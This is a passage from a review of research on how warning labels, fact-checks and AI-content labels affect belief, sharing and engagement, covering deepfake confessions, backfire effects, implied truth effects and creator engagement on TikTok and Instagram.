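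The third experiment, with 223 participants, used a different kind of accusation. In a video, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer appeared to confess that somebody had seen her eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share of participants who believed the confession because of the deepfake video from 87.5% to 56.0%. The average guilt rating was 1.04 for the deepfake with the warning and 2.00 for the genuine video without a warning.

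A simple explanation would be that many participants didn't believe the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at those who had seen a warning and the deepfake, and who said they thought the video was fake:

| Experiment | Thought the video was fake | Average guilt rating in this group | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 75 | 0.87 | 53.8% |
| 2 (general or specific warning) | 47 of 74 | 0.43 | 44.7% |
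| 3 | 30 of 50 | 0.67 | 50.0% |

In the first experiment, the people who thought the video was fake gave the same average guilt rating as the whole group that saw the warning, so disbelief in the warning can't explain the result. However, Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" fake together, so some of these people may have had doubts about whether the confession was fake, which would give them some reason to stay suspicious.

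The fictional setting is a more serious problem. John Carter exists only in the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. The experiments are good evidence that a warning reduces a deepfake's influence without eliminating it, but the remaining influence could be quite different for a real person whom viewers already know.

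### Discrediting the witness as well

If a warning isn't enough, a second reason to distrust a video might help. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, using a deepfake of a witness who accused a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, of driving away after a crash. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK. Everyone read about the crash, but the control group saw no video.

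In the first experiment, the witness had either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings after hearing her. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to make her less credible, because earlier studies had found prejudice against foreign accents. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners may notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar. The warning reduced guilt ratings about equally for both accents.

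In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction and the warning each lowered guilt ratings, but the warning lowered them more when the witness was introduced as a respected doctor. Participants who heard about the fraud convictions already gave her accusation less weight, so there may have been less influence for the warning to remove.

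Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect that the respected doctor's accusation had without a warning. Spearing and colleagues think the rest may remain because somebody drove the car and participants had no other suspect. If so, naming another driver should reduce the effect more than discrediting the witness, but the experiments didn't test this.

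That explanation fits Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments less well, because without the video there is no bribe to explain, so rejecting the confession leaves no obvious gap. They suggest that some people trust what they see. Many participants who recognised the deepfake mentioned visual defects rather than the warning, so they seem to have judged the video for themselves.

*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) combined three experiments on whether accusations still affect impressions of people after being corrected. It found no conclusive evidence of continued influence, either on how likeable participants found someone or on the inferences participants made. The estimate for inferences was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.52, so the experiments don't rule out a substantial effect.

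### Reputations after the deception is exposed

Deepfakes of well-known politicians provide a more realistic test, because viewers already have opinions about them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to make an extremist speech against immigrants. Other participants watched genuine speeches.

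Participants found deepfakes of politicians much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching the deepfakes. A fact-check straight after the video lowered belief in it further but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. The videos did not change participants' broader political views.

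Most of the damage from the deepfake had faded by the end of the week. The effect of a false claim can therefore fade, just as the effect of a correction can, and a warning that wears off matters less if the harm also fades. But participants saw the video only once or twice. Voters in a real campaign could see a deepfake many times, and in the American part of the experiment a second viewing made the damage worse.

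An earlier study suggests that bad news about an organisation can have a similar effect. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021) gave people a false article about a fictional hospital, followed in some cases by a correction. In the first of two experiments, with 403 participants, people who read that the hospital had very high death rates still expected worse care after the correction, by 0.88 points on a scale from −5 to +5. People who read praise for the hospital's recovery rates also expected worse care after the correction than they had before reading the article.

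The correction reduced the influence of both articles by similar amounts, so this doesn't necessarily mean that corrections work less well on bad news. The correction was also weak. On a scale from −5 to +5, people who read it rated the article's truth at −0.18, compared with 0.28 among those who did not. Many of those who read it may still have half believed the article, so the result is less clear evidence of a gap between belief and attitude than Hameleers and colleagues' experiment.

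### Sharing less without being less influenced

A label can stop someone sharing a post even if they soon forget the warning, because they see it at the same time as the share button. But they may vote, make a medical decision or form an opinion of a colleague much later, when the label is no longer in view. Drops in sharing, like those after community notes on X, therefore can't show how well a label protected the people who saw the post.

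In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, participants also rated how unsuitable Carter was for a public position, on the same scale from −3 to +3. Those who saw the deepfake after a warning gave an average rating of 1.45, compared with 0.13 in the control group. Someone with that opinion might refuse to share the video because it is fake, but still vote against Carter.

None of the deepfake experiments described here tested this by measuring sharing and later judgments in the same people. A direct test would put a deepfake with a warning into a simulated feed, record who shares it, and ask everyone about the person in the video a few weeks later. If the people who didn't share it still thought worse of that person than a control group did, the label would have limited the video's spread without fully protecting its viewers.

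## Whether labels backfire or distort the judgment of other content

People who argue that labels do harm usually point to one of three effects. Labels may strengthen belief in the labelled claim (backfire), make unlabelled falsehoods more believable (implied truth), or make people doubt true content too (general distrust).

Labels very rarely backfire in experiments. Labels on particular posts make unlabelled posts seem slightly truer (implied truth), and broad warnings that don't identify any post can lower trust in true news (general distrust).

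### The Iraq experiment

The fear of backfire comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the article added that an official US report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and no active weapons programme before the invasion. All the students then rated how much they agreed with a statement that Iraq had possessed such weapons and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before US forces arrived.

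Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with.

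Thirty-three people are too few for a precise estimate. If about half of them read each version, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 32-point rise runs from about 0 to about 65 points. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version in spring 2006, the correction instead made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. The researchers suggest that conservatives may have stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, or that the new wording mattered. Together, the two results don't support a general rule that corrections backfire.

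In a later review, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) wrote that backfire had appeared in only two of the original five experiments and that news coverage had exaggerated it. Facebook had cited fear of backfire when it dropped its “disputed” flags in December 2017.

### Larger tests

Large experiments have found little sign of backfire. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. No correction triggered backfire, even on the polarised subjects where it seemed most likely.

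Poynter (2016) described an earlier version of their research, which covered 36 issues and found backfire on one, Iraq's weapons. Even if corrections had no effect, chance would produce about one significant rise in belief in 36 tests at the usual threshold. But the exception was the same issue as in the original experiment, so Iraq in the years after the invasion may have been an unusual case.

Nyhan now describes backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice". In another experiment, Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter found that correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime reduced false beliefs among supporters of both presidential candidates. Martel and Rand also found no backfire from fact-check labels.

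False beliefs can persist for years even when corrections don't backfire. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that such beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating false claims, and fact-checks rarely reach the people who saw the claim. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A label does reach the people who see the claim, because it appears on the post itself.

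### Repeating a false claim to correct it

Corrections could also backfire by making false claims more familiar. People tend to judge familiar statements as true, and a correction usually has to repeat the false claim. Someone might later remember the claim but forget that it was false. The risk should be greatest when people first hear of a claim from its correction.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments, with 1,718 people, on whether correcting a false claim can lead people who hadn't heard it before to believe it. The researchers chose obscure claims and laid them out like social media posts. One group saw the false claims only with a "FALSE" tag and a red cross, much like a label on a platform, while a control group never saw them. The researchers measured belief partly with questions that didn't state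 the claim, because a direct question would have made it familiar to the control group too. Results varied between the experiments, but overall the people who saw only the correction did not have stronger misconceptions than the control group.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested news reports that denied a claim they had not previously mentioned. In one report, a football club's chairman said that a player's absence "was not due to a failed drug test". Across three experiments with 1,156 people, such denials did not backfire, either immediately or after a week, as long as readers had no particular reason to doubt them. In the third experiment, the researchers chose situations that would make readers sceptical of the denial, and found mixed evidence of backfire.

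In Martel and Rand's experiments, labels lowered belief even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. This is some evidence against the concern that users who think the platform is biased might take a label as a sign that there is something to hide, as people can when an interested party denies a claim.

The best evidence for familiarity backfire had come from a 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues, with 120 participants. A list that set vaccine myths against facts seemed to strengthen false beliefs a week later. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the UK and added a list that repeated the myths, marked as myths, without the facts. This second list should have made backfire especially likely. Neither list increased false beliefs, immediately or a week later, and the list with facts reduced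 them.

### How noise can look like backfire

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, even when their beliefs haven't changed. Suppose a woman's belief in a claim stays at 3 on a five-point scale, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 2, 3 or 4. If researchers ask her twice, her second answer has a one-in-three chance of being higher than her first. In a large group of people like her, about a third would seem to believe the claim more the second time.

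Suppose that between the two questions a correction lowers everyone's belief by one point, so the second answer is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. One person in nine will still give a higher answer the second time. A researcher who counted those people would report that the correction backfired for 11% of participants, even though it lowered everyone's belief.

Researchers can detect this mistake by questioning a control group twice without a correction. They can also reduce noise by asking several questions about each belief and averaging the answers. If the errors are unrelated, the average of seven answers has about 2.6 times less noise than a single answer. For this reason, Ecker and colleagues asked seven questions on each vaccine topic, while the original study asked one.

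Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that apparent backfire was strongly linked to how consistently people answer a question when asked again. They suggest that unreliable measures may explain why backfire findings so often fail to replicate, and advise fact-checkers not to withhold corrections for fear of backfire.

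Noise also affects comparisons between separate groups, such as Nyhan and Reifler's conservatives who did and did not see the correction. It can move a small group's average far above or below the true value, though it does not consistently push averages in one direction.

A label may still lead a few people to believe a false post more, even if it lowers belief on average. But that risk gives platforms little reason to leave false posts unlabelled.

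### Why a post without a label can seem truer

The implied truth effect has better support. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue that the effect can come from sound reasoning. If fact-checkers label the false posts they find, a post without a label is either unchecked or checked and found true. The second possibility is a reason to trust the post a little more.

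The size of the increase depends on how many posts the reader thinks fact-checkers examine. Let *p* be the reader's initial estimate of the chance that a post is true, and *c* the chance that fact-checkers have examined it. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, Bayes' rule gives this estimate for a post without a label:

new estimate = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

A reader who gives a post a 50% chance of being true should raise that estimate on seeing that the post has no warning label. The estimate should rise to 80% if the reader thinks fact-checkers examine three-quarters of posts, but only to about 51% if the reader thinks they examine 5%. Pennycook and colleagues' model also allows for fact-checkers' errors, and the estimate still rises.

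In a 2017 experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no labels, while everyone else saw Facebook's "Disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. Compared with the control group, they rated the tagged headlines 0.032 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 and the untagged headlines 0.011 higher (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The increase was not measurably different for true and false headlines. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the tag.

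The tag also worked about twice as well on false headlines that suited the participant's politics as on those that did not, the opposite of what the theory of political backfire predicts.

### Marking true posts as well

In the model, fact-checkers could remedy this by labelling the true posts they find as well as the false ones. A missing label would then mean only that nobody has checked the post, so readers could infer nothing from it about the post's accuracy.

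Pennycook and colleagues tested this with 1,568 people who said they were willing to share political content on social media. The researchers told them that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels. A second group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing:

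| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With "FALSE" labels only, willingness to share an unlabelled false headline rose by 6.4 points. When the researchers added "TRUE" labels, it fell slightly below the level in the group without labels. Participants' explanations fit the model. With "FALSE" labels only, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% when there were "TRUE" labels too.

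The remedy of labelling confirmed headlines as true also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no label. On a platform, people would then share fewer accurate stories that nobody had checked, such as those from a small local newspaper. Fact-checkers would also have to spend time confirming true posts instead of looking for false ones.

The size of the effect in this experiment may not apply to platforms. Participants had read that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, so they could reasonably take a missing label as a sign that a headline was accurate. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

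### When labels would raise belief in false posts overall

A small implied truth effect can matter more than a larger label effect if it applies to many more posts. Suppose 100 false posts circulate, all equally popular, and 30% of readers believe each one when there are no labels. A label lowers belief in its own post by 9 percentage points, to 21%. The table shows average belief across all 100 posts, depending on how much the labels raise belief in each unlabelled post:

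| Posts with a label | No implied truth effect | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.0% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 28.2% | 29.0% | 30.6% |
| 25 | 27.8% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| 40 | 26.4% | 27.0% | 28.2% |

If a label lowers belief in a false post by 9 points but raises belief in each unlabelled one by 3, a platform with 100 false posts has to label 25 of them to keep average belief from rising. The labels then lower belief by 25 × 9 = 225 points in total, and the other 75 posts gain 75 × 3 = 225. If the platform labels only 10 posts, average belief in false posts goes up. If each unlabelled post gains only 1 point, labelling 10 is enough.

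The share of false posts that a platform must label to break even is the implied truth effect divided by the sum of that effect and the warning effect. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labels do net harm if they cover fewer than a third of false headlines. Applying the formula to their sharing experiment gives a similar figure, 32%, while the accuracy ratings in their first experiment give 26%.

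Real coverage is probably well below that. On X, only about a fifth of the fact-checked posts that Indicator examined had notes, and Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that about 41% of a noted post's views come after the note appears. If posts with and without notes are equally popular, a note accompanies only about 8% of all views of fact-checked posts. At that coverage, notes would lower average belief only if the implied truth effect were less than about a tenth of a note's own effect. It may be that small, since readers who rarely see notes have little reason to think that X has checked everything else. Pennycook and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it is, because they labelled half or more of the false headlines.

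True posts also gain from the implied truth effect, so average belief in false posts doesn't capture the full effect of labels. In the sharing experiment, "FALSE" labels reduced willingness to share false headlines, labelled and unlabelled combined, from 29.8% to about 21%, while willingness to share true ones rose from 40.9% to 44.5%. Discernment, the gap between the two, therefore improved from 11 points to about 23. But among unlabelled headlines alone it fell to about 8 points, so participants became worse at telling true from false where there was no label.

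### AI labels and images without them

A label for AI-made images could have a similar side effect if people assume that an image without one is a genuine photograph. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. A third group saw no labels. Participants judged whether the event in each image had really happened.

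Both labels lowered belief in the event shown by about 0.27 standard deviations, with no measurable difference between them. Belief in events shown in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the label's effect. At that ratio, a platform would need to label about 17% of AI images for the fall in belief in labelled images to offset the rise in belief in unlabelled ones.

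That calculation assumes that unlabelled AI images gain as much as real photographs, which is uncertain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. If only real photographs gain, the side effect is useful, because people become more willing to believe real images. But the difference between the two rises was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to answer the question.

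Their participants were also young, averaging 31 years old, and rated their own internet skills highly. People with less experience of AI images might draw different conclusions from a missing label.

### Warnings that make people doubt true content

Labels on particular posts tend to raise trust in the posts around them, but a general warning can lower trust in everything. Readers who see a notice at the top of a feed that some posts are false can't tell which ones it refers to, and may become more suspicious of them all.

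*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier evidence that warnings can make people doubt genuine content. Clayton and colleagues, and separately Freeze and colleagues, found that general warnings about misinformation can reduce trust in true headlines and articles as well as false ones. Ternovski and colleagues found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve political videos, whether real or fake. According to Lewis and colleagues, warnings about specific content avoid at least some of this damage.

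A general warning can still do more good than harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a filmed confession, a general warning about deepfakes reduced the deepfake's influence about twice as much as the genuine video's. Specific warnings carry a different risk, because they can be wrongly attached to true content. A false warning on the genuine video reduced its influence more than the general warning did.

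### Finding one fake among five videos

Lewis and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether a warning helps people spot a deepfake for themselves. Their 1,093 participants in the UK watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos, while two groups saw four genuine videos and one deepfake. One of these two groups first read an explanation of deepfakes and a warning that at least one video was fake.

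Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to say that something in the videos was out of the ordinary (32.9%) than people who saw only genuine videos (34.1%).

In the group with the warning, only 21.6% of people selected just the deepfake. Another 45% selected more than one video, so they suspected at least one genuine video. The rest selected a single video that was genuine. People who were more confident in their ability to detect deepfakes were not measurably more accurate.

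The 21.6% figure probably understates people's ability to detect deepfakes, because participants had to judge all five videos correctly to succeed. Someone who is right about each video 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of leading detection software when the study appeared, would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. Among participants who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Many of those who chose several may have included it too, but the researchers counted their answers as wrong.

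Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people suspicious of the genuine videos too. Their experiment can't confirm this, because nobody without a warning had to say which videos were fake. The wording "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several.

General suspicion can do a lot of harm when fakes are rare, as Lewis and colleagues' mathematical model helps to show. Suppose 5 of every 100 videos are fake, and a viewer suspects 60% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine videos. The viewer then suspects 3 fakes and 9.5 genuine videos, so 24% of the suspicions are correct. If a general warning leads the viewer to suspect 80% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine videos, the viewer catches one more fake but wrongly suspects 19 more genuine videos, and only 12% of the suspicions are correct.

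With a warning on the fake video itself, viewers would not have to identify the fake, but they would have to trust whoever added the warning. Lewis and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should try to earn trust in their labels instead of expecting people to detect deepfakes by eye.

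## Labels that say content was made with AI

Readers tend to treat AI involvement as a sign that a claim is false, although a label saying that content was made with AI doesn't assess whether the claim is true. In experiments, these labels lower belief in misleading images but do little to discourage people from sharing them. They can also reduce the number of likes honest creators get.

### From "made with AI" to "false"

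*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how the content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead.

A reader can sensibly use how content was made to judge whether it is likely to mislead. Suppose someone believes that half of all AI-made news pictures are misleading, compared with a tenth of other pictures. Learning that AI made a particular picture gives this person good reason to doubt it, even without a fact-checker's verdict. But the same reasoning could lead them to wrongly doubt an accurate article because its author translated it with a chatbot.

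Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments treated labels about AI as information about whether content was true. After seeing a labelled post, they rated how much the label had helped them understand whether the content was true. In one experiment, they rated a label about AI 0.21 standard deviations more helpful than a label warning that the image "could mislead people", although only the warning was about truth. In another, they rated the AI label somewhat less helpful than labels such as "False".

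Readers may also overestimate how much of the work AI did. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated. Participants found the headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether they were true or false, because they assumed AI had made up the whole story.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, 911 participants saw social media content with either no label or one of ten label designs. The labels made them more likely to think the content was AI-made, though their trust in the label depended on its design.

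### Misleading images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw a screenshot of one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they were arresting him. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw a label in a small banner under the image.

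The first experiment, with 3,223 people, compared four banners. "AI-Generated" described media generated by AI, "Artificial" described edited or digitally altered content, and "Manipulated" described media that somebody had "altered, manipulated, or fabricated". "False" referred to a review by independent fact-checkers. In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, the banners said that AI had generated the image, that somebody had altered it, or that it could mislead people. Two more banners combined the last statement with one of the others.

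Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. They then worked on unrelated tasks before rating how far they believed the post's claim. The table shows the changes compared with the control group, in standard deviations:

| Label | Belief | Sharing | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
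| First experiment: average of the other three labels | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| First experiment: all labels | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Second experiment: "AI-Generated" alone | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Second experiment: average of the other four labels | −0.26 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Second experiment: all labels | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

The averages for the other labels, and the effect of "AI-Generated" on belief in the second experiment, were calculated from the published results, assuming groups of equal size.

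The "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in both experiments but had no measurable effect on sharing or liking. The effect on belief was modest.

Across the two experiments, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by an average of about 0.19 standard deviations and sharing by about 0.06. The difference is 0.13, with a rough confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.24, so the label probably affects belief more than sharing.

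An AI-made picture can still be funny or striking when people know that the event never happened, so the label may remove only one of their reasons to share it. A label such as "False" or "Manipulated" could also make sharing embarrassing, which would explain why those labels had more effect. In the first experiment, "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" each reduced both sharing and liking.

The label "Artificial" reduced sharing even though it described only how the content was made, so a label's effect did not depend solely on whether it described process or harm. A similar label in the second experiment lowered sharing by 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Wording that suggests tampering may discourage people from sharing more than a neutral reference to AI does, but there is little evidence for this.

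Taken together, the labels reduced liking about as much as sharing in both experiments, which is further evidence that labels affect liking. In the second experiment, many of the effects on engagement were no longer significant after Wittenberg and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

A label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people had the largest effect on belief, lowering it by 0.34 standard deviations. The two statements lowered belief by about 0.23 and 0.21 when they appeared separately, so the combined effect was smaller than their sum of 0.44. This may be because readers who saw only the AI statement had already guessed that the image might mislead them, but the shortfall could also be due to chance.

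Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first, even with only one post on the screen, so the effects on a real feed may be smaller. People who believe the content less because of a label may still treat the person shown in it unfairly, as the experiments on deepfake confessions found.

### When the label lowers belief in true posts

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their experiments can't show whether labelling content as AI-made improves discernment. An experiment in China between March and May 2024 tested this with text, and the label made discernment worse.

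The 433 participants read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random either without a label or with a red line at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

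The label lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.21 points. The published coefficients imply that it also raised the ratings of false posts by about 0.71 points, so the gap between true and false posts shrank by 0.92 points. The label lowered the ratings of true posts more among participants with more negative attitudes to AI.

The researchers know of no earlier study that found this pattern. They suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual, but expect a good scientific explanation to show human expertise and find it lacking. They also point to more favourable attitudes to AI in China than in the West. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't test them.

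A simpler possible explanation is that the label only made people less sure of their judgment, which would have moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen true posts that scored above 3.5 in a trial run and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so ratings would have fallen for true posts and risen for false ones. Posts of middling plausibility would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment had none. It used only eight posts, all on health, so it is weak evidence that labels saying content was made with AI generally make false claims more believable.

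The fall in belief in true posts is less surprising, because Altay and Gilardi found the same with headlines. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which AI labels reduced belief in true claims illustrated with AI. Unlike an accurate fact-check label, an AI-made label appears on true content as well as false, and readers believe both less.

### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

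A label saying that content was made with AI seems to matter much less when the content is an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

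Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The label had no significant effect on this increase, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they would share it.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. A drop of 1.73 points would be about 18% of the message's persuasive effect.

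Gallegos and colleagues found that a message labelled as written by AI still persuaded readers. Disbelief in the label can't explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. Only 31% of those without a label thought that AI had written the message, so the label gave many readers new information about the author.

A likely reason is that readers can weigh the evidence and expert endorsements in the messages without knowing who collected them. A photograph, however, persuades people by seeming to record a real event, so viewers who learn that AI made the picture lose that reason to believe the claim.

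The label's wording, "expert AI model", is more flattering than a platform would normally use and could have offset some readers' distrust. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people held firm views, so that the messages would have a chance of persuading them. They collected the data in July 2024, and people's attitudes to AI may have changed since.

The author's identity may have mattered to some older participants, who as a group moved 3.1 points less towards the policy when told that the author was an AI model than when told it was a human expert. Most labelling laws, however, would leave human writing unlabelled, so the comparison with unlabelled messages is a better guide to a law's effect.

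Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Together with Gallegos and colleagues' result, this suggests that labelling content as AI-made is a weak defence against persuasion by AI.

### Fewer likes for creators

The clearest evidence that labelling content as AI-made changes users' behaviour comes from posts mostly unrelated to misinformation. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-made content. According to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, an article in the newsletter Science Says, the latest version of the study covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer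 comments and shares combined.

Platform data alone can't fully separate the label's effect from that of the content. A creator who starts using AI may also start making duller videos. Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight experiments, in which disclosure again reduced engagement.

Carney and colleagues attribute the fall to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond that people form with creators they follow. Viewers assumed that a creator who used AI had put in less effort, and felt less close to that creator. Science Says reports that perceived effort fell by 15.6% and connection by 14.5%. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the result.

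A disclosure that mentions effort does less harm to engagement, which is consistent with the idea that effort explains the fall. The fall disappeared when viewers thought the AI tool was complex and took work to use.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a similar pattern in two experiments at Copenhagen Business School, with 325 and 371 participants. Participants looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and others were rational, such as a product description.

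The university's own account, by Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the approximate fall in emotional engagement compared with posts labelled human-created:

| Label | Emotional posts | Rational posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | 24 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| AI-generated | 46 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The labels also reduced people's willingness to like and share the posts. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, told Sørensen that users expect a real person behind an emotional post, and that they accept AI more readily as a tool than as the creator. The fall was about 13 points smaller when participants viewed an emotional post before learning that AI had enhanced it. Telling them afterwards made no difference for fully AI-generated posts.

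These effects are far larger than the one on TikTok, partly because they come from a comparison with pictures labelled as human-created. Platforms don't normally use that label, and it may make a post more attractive than it would be with no label. Participants in an experiment also look at labels that users of an app would scroll past. Wessel says that, by Meta's figures, only about 0.006% of users engage with its AI labels.

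### Why some studies find no fall in engagement

Wittenberg and colleagues found almost no change in liking after an "AI-Generated" label, which does not necessarily contradict the TikTok result, because a fall that small would be easy to miss in a survey. If 30% of viewers would like a post and a label lowers that by 7.5%, to 27.75%, the fall is 2.25 percentage points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The confidence interval in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment ran from −0.14 to 0.09, which includes a fall of that size.

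*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Engagement varies so much between videos that a difference of 7% could go undetected. Some viewers will also have recognised the unlabelled videos as AI-made, which would reduce any difference.

Sample size is probably only part of the explanation, because the kind of post also matters. Wittenberg and colleagues' participants saw a stranger's post about a politician or celebrity, so they had no bond with the poster that a label could weaken. TikTok users, by contrast, often follow the creators whose videos they watch. If this explanation is right, an AI-made label should reduce likes more for a popular travel influencer than for an anonymous account that posts fake news pictures.

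Readers also draw different conclusions from an AI label depending on the content it accompanies. A "made with AI" label on a news picture suggests that the event may not have happened. On a personal video it suggests that the creator made little effort, and on a policy argument it may suggest competence, especially if the label includes the word "expert". A single average for the effect of these labels would therefore hide important differences.

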